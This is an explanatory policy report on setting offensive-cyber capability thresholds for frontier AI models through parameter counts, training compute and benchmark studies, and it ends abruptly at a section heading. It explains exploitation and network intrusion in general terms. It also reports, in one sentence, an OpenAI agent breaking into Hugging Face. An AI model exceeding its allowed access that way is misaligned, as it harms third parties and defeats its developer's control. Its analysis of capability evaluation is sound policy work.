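# Defining a capability bar for frontier AI models in cybersecurity: parameters, pre-training compute and benchmark scores

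## What a capability bar is, who has set one and what it must measure

A capability bar is a stated level of offensive cyber capability at which a rule, a release decision or a safeguard takes effect. Offensive cyber capability is how well an artificial intelligence (AI) model can find flaws in software, turn them into working attacks and move through a computer network. Governments use capability bars to decide which models their agencies should examine before release. AI companies use them to decide when to monitor a model more closely, offer it to fewer customers or delay its release. The United States government has had a written bar since June 2026, and several AI companies wrote theirs earlier.

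A capability bar takes only a sentence or two to write down. Applying it is harder, because someone has to decide whether a particular model meets it, usually within weeks and often before the public has seen the model.

### The basic terms

The models discussed here take in text and write text in reply, including program code and commands for other software. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is the model's size. Training starts with pre-training, a long general stage in which the model learns to predict enormous quantities of text. Pre-training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, used in this stage. Post-training then shapes the model for particular work and conduct, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards successful attempts at a task.

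Testers use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, to measure what a model can do. Parameter count and pre-training compute describe only the model's size and the computation used to pre-train it. They are still attractive to people writing rules because a developer knows both before running any tests.

A model only produces text, so testers also need a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. When the model writes a command, the harness runs it on a real computer and returns the output, which the model uses to write the next command. A benchmark score therefore measures the model and the harness together.

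In computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw that an outsider could use. An exploit is a working method of using that flaw to make a system do what its owner did not allow. A patch repairs the flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability for which the software's maker has no patch yet, typically because the maker does not know about it.

An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download and run. A closed model's parameters stay on the developer's servers and customers send requests to it, so the developer can monitor requests, refuse some of them and shut the service off. The developer loses all of these controls after an open-weight release.

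### Over a line, or ahead of another model

People use capability bars to decide whether a model is above a fixed line or whether one model exceeds another. The measurement has to meet different requirements for each, although a benchmark score seems to answer both questions.

Suppose testers set a bar at 60 points on some benchmark, and that with good tools model A would score 65 and model B would score 75. If a poor harness lowers both scores by 10 points, the testers still rank B above A correctly, but they wrongly conclude that A, at 55, falls below the bar. If the harness instead lowers only B's score, by 15 points, A gets 65 and B gets 60, so the ranking is wrong even though both models still reach the bar. Comparing models therefore requires equal conditions, while testing them against a fixed bar requires conditions good enough to bring out what a model can really do, plus some reason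 to believe that 60 points corresponds to a level of danger that matters.

Deciding whether a model belongs in a government review requires a fixed line, as does a company's promise to add safeguards at a given level. Other decisions require comparing models. An agency that wants to give rural hospitals a tool for finding flaws in their own systems needs to know which available model is best at it, and a threshold can't be used to rank them. A regulator considering holding back a closed model should check whether an equally skilled open-weight model is already on the internet, since holding back the closed one would then achieve little. Deciding whether a new version is a large enough advance on the last one to deserve a fresh review also requires a comparison. This last case matters in what follows because officials in Washington have described their bar both as a fixed line and as a comparison.

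### Executive Order 14409

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. He had called off an earlier signing because he did not want the federal government to slow innovation, according to CBS News's *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. An earlier draft had a 90-day timeline for companies to submit their models. David Sacks, formerly the president's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, objected to it in person, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). The signed version, which Sacks supported, has a maximum of 30 days.

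In section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump gave a group of departments 60 days to do two jobs. The first was to build a classified benchmarking process for "the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models" and determine the capability bar, the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The second was to design a voluntary framework under which developers could ask the government whether a model in development meets that designation, give it access to covered models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", and help choose those partners, who get access before any general release. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

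The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles US signals intelligence and protects national security systems, makes the determination and must consult the National Cyber Director and several other officials. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets this as having one official both set the standard and decide whether a given model meets it.

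The order provides for a line, a test and an official in charge, but contains no public statement of where the line is. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) notes that the order does not define a covered frontier model. It also lists ways the review could miss dangerous models: major developers might decline to take part, the agencies might draw the criteria too narrowly, or the review might be too short to reveal the risks.

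In a post quoted by NewsBusters in *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, Sacks wrote that participants in the discussions had agreed to limit the scope to models that represent "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Anthropic's model Mythos. Incremental new versions of existing models would fall outside it. The White House science office took a similar line and denied that the government was overseeing all new models. NewsBusters is a partisan site, but it quoted the posts directly. A larger reservation is that the order does not contain the phrase "step-change". Sacks's account of what participants meant may well guide officials, but it does not bind the NSA Director.

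Within ten days the administration had acted by another route, when the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 12 June. It lifted them on 30 June. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, describes the June action as the government forcing Anthropic to pull its two most powerful models from the market. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) attributes the action to "security fears", and the Congressional Research Service wrote of a model "showing advanced cyber capabilities". None of the three sources reports a benchmark, score or capability level that the government had made public as its criterion, so another developer could not have worked out from the episode whether its own next model might be treated the same way. *What Should Be Done* adds that by late June OpenAI's GPT-5.6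 also appeared to be going only to a small set of US companies, at the government's request.

On 3 August a White House official said that the voluntary framework "was complete by the deadline" but would not say what was in it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the text with selected companies and told them that the government would not publish it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. Attendees could not scan or photograph the document, so their companies have since been working largely from memory.

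The public information about the definition comes from people who were briefed. They told Axios, for its *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, that a covered frontier model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. They found no clear definition of "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk" in the text. The framework excludes open models. Five weeks later, companies were still asking how to define a covered model, and one source summed up the government's position as "you know what I mean" in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September.

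These three descriptions of the bar pick out different sets of models. The text of the order implies a fixed threshold. Sacks's step-change compares a model with what came before it. "State-of-the-art", if it means the best so far, compares a model with the whole field. The table applies each description to six invented models, listed in order of release. It arbitrarily sets the threshold at 60 points and counts a gain of 10 points over the same developer's previous model as a step-change.

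| Model | Score | Above the threshold of 60? | Step-change of 10 points? | Best score so far? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A, version 1 | 48 | No | No predecessor | Yes |
| Developer A, version 2 | 56 | No | No | Yes |
| Developer A, version 3 | 64 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Developer A, version 4 | 72 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Developer B, version 1 | 50 | No | No predecessor | No |
| Developer B, version 2 | 62 | Yes | Yes | No |

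Developer A gains 24 points in small increments and never makes a step-change. This shows the obvious weakness of a rule based on step-changes, which is that a company that releases often enough can improve by any amount without triggering it. Officials could avoid this by comparing each new model with the last one they reviewed, and perhaps they intend to. Developer B's second version is above the threshold and clearly better than its predecessor, but it is not the best in the field, so under a strict reading of "state-of-the-art" the government would have no interest in it. If developer B published the model's parameters, the August definition would exclude it whatever its score.

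The NSA may have resolved all this in the classified process, but nobody outside can tell, and the public record has grown very little since August. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had submitted its new model, Astra, for review and found the process "productive". CBS News pointed out that neither the companies nor the administration have to release results or say who took part. The framework was still unreleased on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models the framework covers among the things that remained unclear.

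Later announcements have dealt with supervision rather than a level of capability. On 29 September six companies signed a voluntary accord with the president that commits them to internal controls, a team to check those controls, and outside audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 4 October Trump announced an interagency "Super Intelligence Force", which is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027 if the count runs from the announcement. On 3 December officials and signatories agreed on deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026): an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls and a first board-level review of compliance by 31 January 2027. None of these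 deadlines concerns the definition of a covered frontier model.

How much the missing definition matters depends partly on how voluntary the framework is. The order states explicitly that it creates no licence. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the arrangement "voluntary" in name only, and the Foundation for American Innovation had reached much the same view in June, citing the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6. If they are right, developers are already planning releases around a threshold that most of them have never seen. Semafor reported a different worry from industry, that companies outside the briefings may not opt in because they know too little about the framework.

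### The companies' written levels

AI companies publish their bars, which makes them easier to examine. They are not much easier to apply.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which commits the company to safeguards at stated levels of risk, defines two cyber levels. A model is at the High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, either by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets (systems with competent defences) or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. A model is at the Critical level if, with tools but no human help, it can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a broad goal. The High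 level requires safeguards before the model is released to users, and the Critical level also requires them during development. Astra is the first model to have reached OpenAI's highest cyber level, as Axios noted in September.

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* of February 2025 sets a single critical threshold for cyber operations. A model crosses it if its material help would enable a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber work, to discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation.

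The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, defined one cyber level as a model that could enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks, such as those that disrupt critical national infrastructure. By February 2025, the corresponding level was instead a model that cuts the cost of high-impact attacks by an order of magnitude or more. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, also from February 2025, describes outcomes, including the fully automated compromise of a corporate network that follows best security practice, with every patch installed and multi-factor authentication in place.

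Each of these bars specifies a harm, and most also specify who causes it: an amateur in Google's first version, a moderately skilled person in Amazon's, and the model itself in OpenAI's Critical level and Meta's corporate-network bar. None of the definitions mentions a state, although the same model might help a state that employs experienced hackers more by adding speed than by adding skill. None includes a benchmark score either. Google's comes closest to a number by requiring an order-of-magnitude reduction in cost, so an evaluator has to work out what a high-impact attack costs today.

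The choice of actor determines which experiment could show whether a model meets the threshold. To apply Amazon's threshold literally, an evaluator would recruit moderately skilled people and randomly assign them to two groups, one with the model and the other with ordinary tools and the internet. The evaluator would then count how many people in each group find a new, high-value vulnerability and build an exploit for it. Somebody must decide beforehand what counts as high-value and how large a gap between the groups counts as material. Suppose 2 of 50 people succeed without the model and 6 of 50 succeed with it. The success rate has tripled, but 44 of the people with the model still failed, and the threshold's wording doesn't specify whether that difference is material.

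Testing for OpenAI's Critical level requires no volunteers, since the level concerns a model that works without human intervention. An evaluator can run the model against hardened systems and observe the results, but must still judge how many systems count as "many" and which count as hardened.

There is a reasonable case for leaving numbers out of a capability bar, because a benchmark can become too easy or prove faulty within a year. A company that had tied its bar to a score would then have to keep rewriting its policy, whereas a description such as "automated attacks on hardened networks" keeps its meaning. The drawback is that whoever interprets the test results decides whether a model has reached the bar. For a company's own bar, that is normally the company that built the model and wants to sell it.

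### What offensive capability consists of

The definitions above combine several skills. A model can be strong in one and weak in another, so it helps to separate them by following a single attack from the beginning.

A server program might set aside 64 bytes of memory for a username and then copy in whatever a visitor types without checking the length. A longer name overwrites the neighbouring memory. Someone can find this flaw by reading the code and noticing the missing check, or by feeding the program odd inputs until it crashes and then working out why. The work is largely patient reading, often through a great deal of code without flaws.

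At this stage the attacker can only crash the program. To build an exploit, the attacker must choose the surplus bytes so that they overwrite a particular value, such as the address of the processor's next instruction, and make the program do what the attacker wants. Modern systems defend against this by putting code at unpredictable addresses and refusing to execute memory that should only hold data. The attacker may need another flaw that leaks an address. They then have to assemble the attack from fragments of the program's own code, and one wrong byte usually makes it fail.

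A working exploit gives the attacker a foothold on one machine, possibly a web server with nothing valuable on it. To move through the network, the attacker must search that machine for stored passwords and keys, try them on other machines, gain administrator rights somewhere, and reach the customer database or the backup system before anyone notices. This requires planning over many steps with partial information. It does not always require the earlier skills, since many real intrusions begin with a stolen password or an old flaw that the owner never patched.

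An intrusion becomes harder to complete as the number of steps grows, even if no single step is harder. If an intrusion takes ten steps in a row and a model succeeds at each with a probability of 90 per cent, it completes the whole chain about 35 per cent of the time (0.9^10). At 99 per cent per step, it does so about 90 per cent of the time. A nine-point gain on single steps might look small on a benchmark of short tasks, but it makes the model much more reliable at whole intrusions. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the model cannot retry a failed step. Real attackers can retry, though each failure gives the defenders another chance to notice them.

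How dangerous a model is also depends on who uses it. An expert who is good at moving through networks but slow at finding flaws gains a lot from a model with the opposite strengths. A novice with the same model may end up with a list of flaws and no idea what to do next. So to be dangerous, a model needs only the offensive capabilities that its user lacks.

The written bars cover different capabilities. Amazon's threshold concerns finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, Meta's corporate-network outcome concerns the whole intrusion, and OpenAI's High level accepts either route. A model that excels at finding and exploiting flaws but struggles to move through a network could plausibly cross Amazon's threshold and qualify as High at OpenAI, yet fall short of Meta's corporate-network outcome on identical results. A benchmark made up only of flaw-finding tasks can contribute to a decision under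 Amazon's wording but is nearly useless for one under Meta's.

Finding flaws is also the part that defenders want most. Trump's order sets up a clearinghouse in which the government and industry are to coordinate scanning for vulnerabilities, validate what they find and distribute patches. A covered frontier model could do the scanning. A model that scores high on this part is both useful and dangerous, and the score alone doesn't show whether it will do more good or harm.

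### From a test result to risk in the world

A benchmark measures what a model achieved on certain tasks under certain conditions. Risk also depends on who can use the model, what they want, what safeguards limit them, and how well their targets are defended. Suppose one company offers a model to 50 vetted security teams and logs everything they do with it, while a rival publishes the parameters of an equally capable model for anyone to download. The two models would get the same score on every test, but the published one would pose a much greater danger to a badly maintained hospital network.

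Test conditions can make a model look more or less capable than it is. A test may overstate a model's ability if the target contains a flaw known to the testers, has no security staff watching it, and does not penalise clumsy attacks. Tests can also understate ability. Nguyen, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues in *The AI Security Executive Order Is Finally Here* that frontier systems have no fixed ceiling, because their behaviour changes with further training, the software around them and the setting in which people use them. He warns that a model that looks unremarkable in isolated testing could become a potent cyber tool inside an automated pipeline with access to real infrastructure. In large part for this reason, he regards the definition of a covered frontier model as the order's most consequential provision and its hardest to carry out. The NSA would be designating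 only the model, although an attacker would also use everything built around it.

An AI model may also do damage without a malicious user, although the usual account assumes one. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent (a model that acts through tools with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported the breach in September as a gap in the White House's plan, since the final framework has no process for publicly reporting real-world incidents that advanced models cause before their release. A review in the weeks before launch comes too late if a model does damage while the developer is still training or testing it. A bar meant to prevent such damage has to apply during development, as OpenAI's Critical level does.

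## Using parameter count

The developer sets a model's parameter count before training begins, by choosing the model's design. The model converts text into lists of numbers, and each layer multiplies those lists by its parameters to produce the lists for the next layer. A step that turns a list of 10,000 numbers into another list of 10,000 uses 100 million parameters, one for each pairing of an input with an output. The parameter count is the total across all layers. It measures how much a model could store, but not what the model can do, because a new model filled with random numbers has the same count as the finished one.

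### The case for counting

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its parameters exactly, so a regulator, a rival and the developer will all get the same total. Unlike a benchmark score, the total doesn't depend on the quality of the test harness.

Larger models also tend to be more capable when one developer trains several models in the same way, because they have more room to store patterns. *Your Security Shouldn't Depend on Someone Else's API*, by AISLE, a company that sells an AI security system, gives an example from IBM's specialised security models. IBM's 20-billion-parameter model came first at matching reported bugs to the right type of weakness, and its 4-billion-parameter model came second.

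A model's parameter count limits who can run it on their own machines. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, has about 1.05 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 2.1 terabytes. Holding them requires 27 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips, and the text the model is working on needs additional memory. A 20-billion-parameter model takes up 40 gigabytes and fits on one chip.

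A model's large size is weaker protection against misuse than it looks, because hosting companies rent out access to large open-weight models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated attack on a corporate network, allowing 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt. At the developers' advertised prices, an attempt would cost about $46 with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Hosting companies can log requests and refuse some of them, so large models are still harder to use unobserved than small ones.

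### Parameter count in law

The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by size, requiring "at least tens of billions of parameters". The model also had to perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performed well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. A smaller model therefore fell outside the definition however well it could hack. President Trump had revoked the order by the end of January 2025, when the Federal Register (2025) printed his instructions for reviewing the policies made under it.

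The European Union's AI Act mentions a billion parameters in recital 98, part of its explanatory preamble, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. When the European Commission turned this into a working criterion, it replaced the parameter figure with training compute. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that compute combines the number of parameters and the amount of training data in one figure, which avoids the need for a separate threshold for each.

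The Act's stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to be in this class. The Commission can also designate a model using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the number of users and the model's measured abilities. The annex sets no threshold for parameter count. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* calls for "an overall assessment" of these criteria and does not include parameter count among its examples. The AI Act Service Desk also advises that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive". A high parameter count could support a designation, but it would probably not be enough by itself.

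### Where the count misleads

Many large models use a design called mixture of experts. The developer splits much of the model into parallel blocks, called experts, and a small component called the router picks a few of them for each token. Suppose every token passes through 10 billion shared parameters, and the router picks four out of 100 experts with 1 billion parameters each. The model has 110 billion parameters in total, but only 14 billion are active for any one token. In Mistral Large 4, 49 billion of its 1.05 trillion parameters are active, a little under 5 per cent.

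Memory use depends on total parameters, because the router may pick any expert next and the operator has to keep all of them loaded. The arithmetic for each token depends mainly on active parameters. A rule for models above 100 billion parameters would cover Mistral Large 4 if officials counted total parameters but not if they counted active ones, so the rule has to specify which count applies, which Executive Order 14110 did not do. Counting active parameters would also make the rule easy to avoid, since developers could add experts while using fewer of them at a time.

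A developer can also train a small model for longer. The European Commission's guidelines describe an unnamed model with 3.8 billion parameters that was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, and another with only 600 million parameters that was trained on 36 trillion. Training the smaller model took about 1.7 times as much computation. A rule based on parameter count would rank the larger model far above the smaller one, but the Commission does not report which is more capable.

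Distillation makes parameter count an even weaker guide to a model's ability. A developer has a large "parent" model write answers and worked solutions, then trains a smaller model on them. Because the smaller model learns from good examples instead of raw text, it can become much more capable than other models of its size. Its parameter count does not reflect the parent, and under the Commission's guidelines, the developer does not have to include the parent's training compute in the smaller model's total.

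Distillation can teach the smaller model only what the parent's answers contain, which may limit its hacking skills. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, has accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve its open-weight model Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent on ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether models can build exploits for known flaws in the Chrome browser, against 76.2 per cent for the leading US models. The article suggests that Anthropic's filters, which block advanced offensive requests, may have left Moonshot with few examples of exploit-building to train on. Neither the accusation nor this explanation has been proven. Even if both are right, a company distilling its own model can switch the filters off, so a small model from a leading developer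 could still acquire the parent's offensive skills.

Storing each parameter less precisely makes a model cheaper to run without changing its parameter count. For *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran GLM-5.2 with one byte per parameter instead of two, which halves the memory needed. To check that this did not significantly hurt the model, CAISI reproduced the developer's published results on a science test and a mathematics test. Neither test involves hacking, so they are only indirect evidence that the model's hacking ability was preserved. With half a byte per parameter, Mistral Large 4 would fit on seven H100 chips instead of 27, possibly with some loss of quality.

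Developers of closed models usually don't publish parameter counts, so outside researchers mostly have to guess. A regulator may be able to get the figure. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, EU law requires developers to record the "architecture and number of parameters" in technical documentation that the EU's AI Office can request.

### The AISLE study

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered only to selected organisations, and publicised several old flaws that the model had found. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort, founder and chief scientist of AISLE, reported giving two of those flaws to much smaller and cheaper models. He argues that skill in cybersecurity is "jagged", meaning that it does not rise smoothly with a model's size or price. He also argues that the system around the model, which is the kind of product AISLE sells,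 matters more than the model.

The first flaw was a 17-year-old bug in FreeBSD, an operating system used on servers. The program copies up to 400 bytes from a stranger into a space with room for 96, which is the same kind of mistake as the unchecked username described earlier. Fort gave eight models only the function that contains the flaw, told them that the length of the data comes from the incoming network packet, and asked them to assess the code. Each model got a single request and no tools.

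All eight models found the overflow: GPT-OSS-20b, GPT-OSS-120b, Kimi K2, DeepSeek R1, Qwen3 32B, Gemma 4 31B, Codestral 2508 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, has 20 billion parameters, of which 3.6 billion are active, and costs 11 cents per million tokens.

Fort then asked the models how an attacker might exploit the flaw. He told them which of the system's defences were missing, and that a full attack needed more than 1,000 bytes but the overflow provided only about 304. Mythos Preview had solved this by spreading its attack over 15 network requests. None of the smaller models proposed this. Several proposed other ways around the limit, which Fort found plausible but did not test.

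The second flaw had been in OpenBSD, another operating system, for 27 years. Finding it requires spotting a missing check and working out that numbers very far apart "wrap around", so that two contradictory comparisons can both come out true. Results varied much more than for the first flaw. GPT-OSS-120b, with 5.1 billion active parameters, reconstructed the whole flaw and got an A+ from Fort. Kimi K2 got an A-, DeepSeek R1 a B- and GPT-OSS-20b a C. Qwen3 32B classified the code as secure and got an F.

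After publication, a reader, Chase Brower, pointed out that GPT-OSS-20b also reported a vulnerability in the repaired version of the FreeBSD function. Fort then ran both versions through most of the models again, three times each. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 called the code vulnerable every time, repaired or not. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right in all six runs. This considerably weakens the eight-out-of-eight result, because a program that answered "vulnerable" to everything would have matched it. GPT-OSS-20b did more than that, since it correctly calculated the space left in the faulty version, but its verdict alone was not evidence of whether the flaw was present.

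Fort also reports an older test in which a short program looks vulnerable but discards the user's input. GPT-OSS-20b and DeepSeek R1 correctly identified this, while GPT-OSS-120b and most of the Anthropic and OpenAI models did not. He describes the pattern as close to inverse scaling, in which smaller models do better. That description seems too strong, because most of the closed models have no published size, and OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are unlikely to be small, passed all three of their attempts.

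### Finding a flaw without being shown it

Spotting a flaw in a single function is much easier than finding it in a whole operating system. If a system has 10,000 functions, one of them flawed, and a model flags that one along with 10 per cent of the sound ones, somebody would have to check about 1,000 false alarms to find the real flaw. Fort accepts that his results are an upper bound on what these models would achieve in an unaided search, particularly as some prompts contained hints, such as advice to consider wraparound. He argues that a well-designed harness narrows the search and gives the model the kind of excerpt he tested. AISLE also claims that a 4.7-billion-parameter model in the right harness finds the same flagship flaw. But the harness must also discard the false alarms, and Fort's study did not test a complete system of that kind.

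Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes a somewhat harder test. Vidoc, another security vendor, ran two closed models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, in an open-source harness and gave them a whole file instead of one function. The model first divided the file into chunks, and a separate agent then examined each chunk and could look at other files. The model split the FreeBSD file into 42 chunks, and the flaw was in the thirtieth.

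Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both found the FreeBSD flaw in all three attempts, as well as a flaw in Botan, a cryptography library, that could make a program trust a forged certificate. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw in all three attempts, while GPT-5.4 never found it. Neither model fully identified the flaws in the video software FFmpeg or in wolfSSL, another cryptography library. In the closest attempt on wolfSSL, the model noticed a missing check in the right place but misunderstood what the check was for.

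GPT-OSS-120b therefore solved a problem that GPT-5.4 failed three times. However, GPT-OSS-120b was given the right function, while GPT-5.4 had to find it, so the results don't show that GPT-OSS-120b is better at hacking. GPT-5.4's task was still much narrower than searching an entire system, because Vidoc Security had chosen a file known to contain a flaw. Vidoc's results also provide little direct evidence about size, since neither company has published a parameter count for its model.

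The gap between models is wider when they have to build an exploit. In tests on Chrome's JavaScript engine, Anthropic found that every language model could reach or trigger the flaws it was given, but only models since Opus 4.6 made any progress on the next stage of an exploit. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 gained full control in none of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the leading US models did so in 20. Fort himself thinks the boundary is probably around here, between reasoning about an exploit and inventing a new way to deliver one.

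His study shows that a model with a few billion active parameters can recognise and explain some serious flaws once someone has isolated the code. A regulator who exempted all small models would therefore exempt some that are useful for part of an attack. The study doesn't establish that small models can carry out the rest, or that size makes no difference. The exploit results don't justify using size as a measure either, because the models that did better may owe more to their training than to extra parameters.

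### Ranking five models

CAISI and AISI have tested newer open-weight models, but their reports give scores without parameter counts. Fort's study includes both for five models, all older than the current open-weight leaders. Qwen3 32B and Gemma 4 31B are "dense", meaning every parameter is active for every token. The table gives each model's rank in brackets.

| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Grade on the OpenBSD flaw | Repaired FreeBSD code correctly called safe |
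|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 (1) | 37 (1) | B- (3) | 0 of 3 runs |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 120 (2) | 5.1 (4) | A+ (1) | 3 of 3 runs |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 (3) | 32 (2) | F (5) | 2 of 3 runs |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 (4) | 31 (3) | B+ (2) | 0 of 1 run |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 20 (5) | 3.6 (5) | C (4) | 0 of 3 runs |

The five models form ten pairs. The model with more total parameters got the better OpenBSD grade in six pairs, and the model with more active parameters did so in four. Guessing at random would be right in five on average. Of the two GPT-OSS models, which come from the same developer, the larger by either count got the better grade, as the case for parameter count would predict.

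Ten pairs from one flaw, with one graded answer per model, are too few to estimate how closely size and skill are related, but they do show how a rule could go wrong. A threshold of 100 billion total parameters would cover DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS-120b. A threshold of 30 billion active parameters would cover DeepSeek R1, Qwen3 32B and Gemma 4 31B, but not GPT-OSS-120b, which did best on both tests in the table. An official would have to look at the test results before choosing between these rules, even though the main reason for counting parameters was to avoid the tests.

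## Using pre-training compute

Pre-training compute, unlike parameter count, reflects how much text a developer trains a model on. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have relied on compute more than on any other number to identify powerful models. It is a reasonable rough guide to general ability, but hacking is a narrower skill, and developers can improve it in several ways that add little or no pre-training compute.

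### Counting the operations

During training, a model reads a token and predicts what comes next. This takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The training software then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. The total is therefore roughly:

training compute = 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

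The European Commission's guidelines give this formula for dense models. For a mixture-of-experts model, the parameters used per token are the active ones.

Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. This takes 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Another developer trains a mixture-of-experts model, with 1 trillion total parameters and 50 billion active, on 20 trillion tokens. This takes 6 × (50 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP. The second model has about 14 times as many parameters, but training it takes almost the same amount of compute. Using its total parameters instead of its active parameters would give 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 20 times too high.

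A developer can also calculate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. An H100 chip can perform up to 989 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, training the 70-billion-parameter model takes about 3.5 million chip-hours, or 15 days on 10,000 chips. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take nearly eight months on the same chips.

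The Commission accepts any method accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. A developer that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold.

### Thresholds in law

The table lists four rules that have set a threshold for general-purpose models.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | What crossing it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
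| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notification, model evaluations, work to reduce risks, incident reports, cybersecurity | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Reports to the government on training plans, security and the results of adversarial testing | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Public reports on new models, incident reports to the state, and a published safety framework from the largest developers | In force since January 2026 |
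| US AI Diffusion Rule | 10^26 | A licence to export the parameters of closed models | Never enforced, formally rescinded in November 2026 |

The EU's figure covers more than pre-training. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer adds up the compute for pre-training, for fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and for generating training data that it keeps private. If it generates 100 answers and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute for all 100. It can leave out the compute for testing the model and for failed experiments that were useful only for what its staff learned.

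Counting post-training compute can determine whether the Act's stricter duties apply. If pre-training takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP and post-training makes up 20 per cent of the total, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold, although pre-training alone is below it. California's law also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025), Executive Order 14110 did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted.

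A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the EU's threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer may then argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its compute. The Commission gained the power to fine developers on 2 August 2026. It can also amend the threshold, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) still gave as 10^25 in April.

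A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Suppose a company takes a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and uses another 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train it to write exploits. Although this is a very large amount of specialised training, it is less than a third of the original compute, so the company does not take on the provider's duties.

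The AI Diffusion Rule, published in the last days of the Biden administration, had a threshold of 10^26, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was dropping the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule scheduled for publication on 19 November, made this formal. The interim rule's new restrictions concern access to computing power, including large amounts that overseas data centres supply remotely to companies from countries under a US arms embargo.

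### The case for compute

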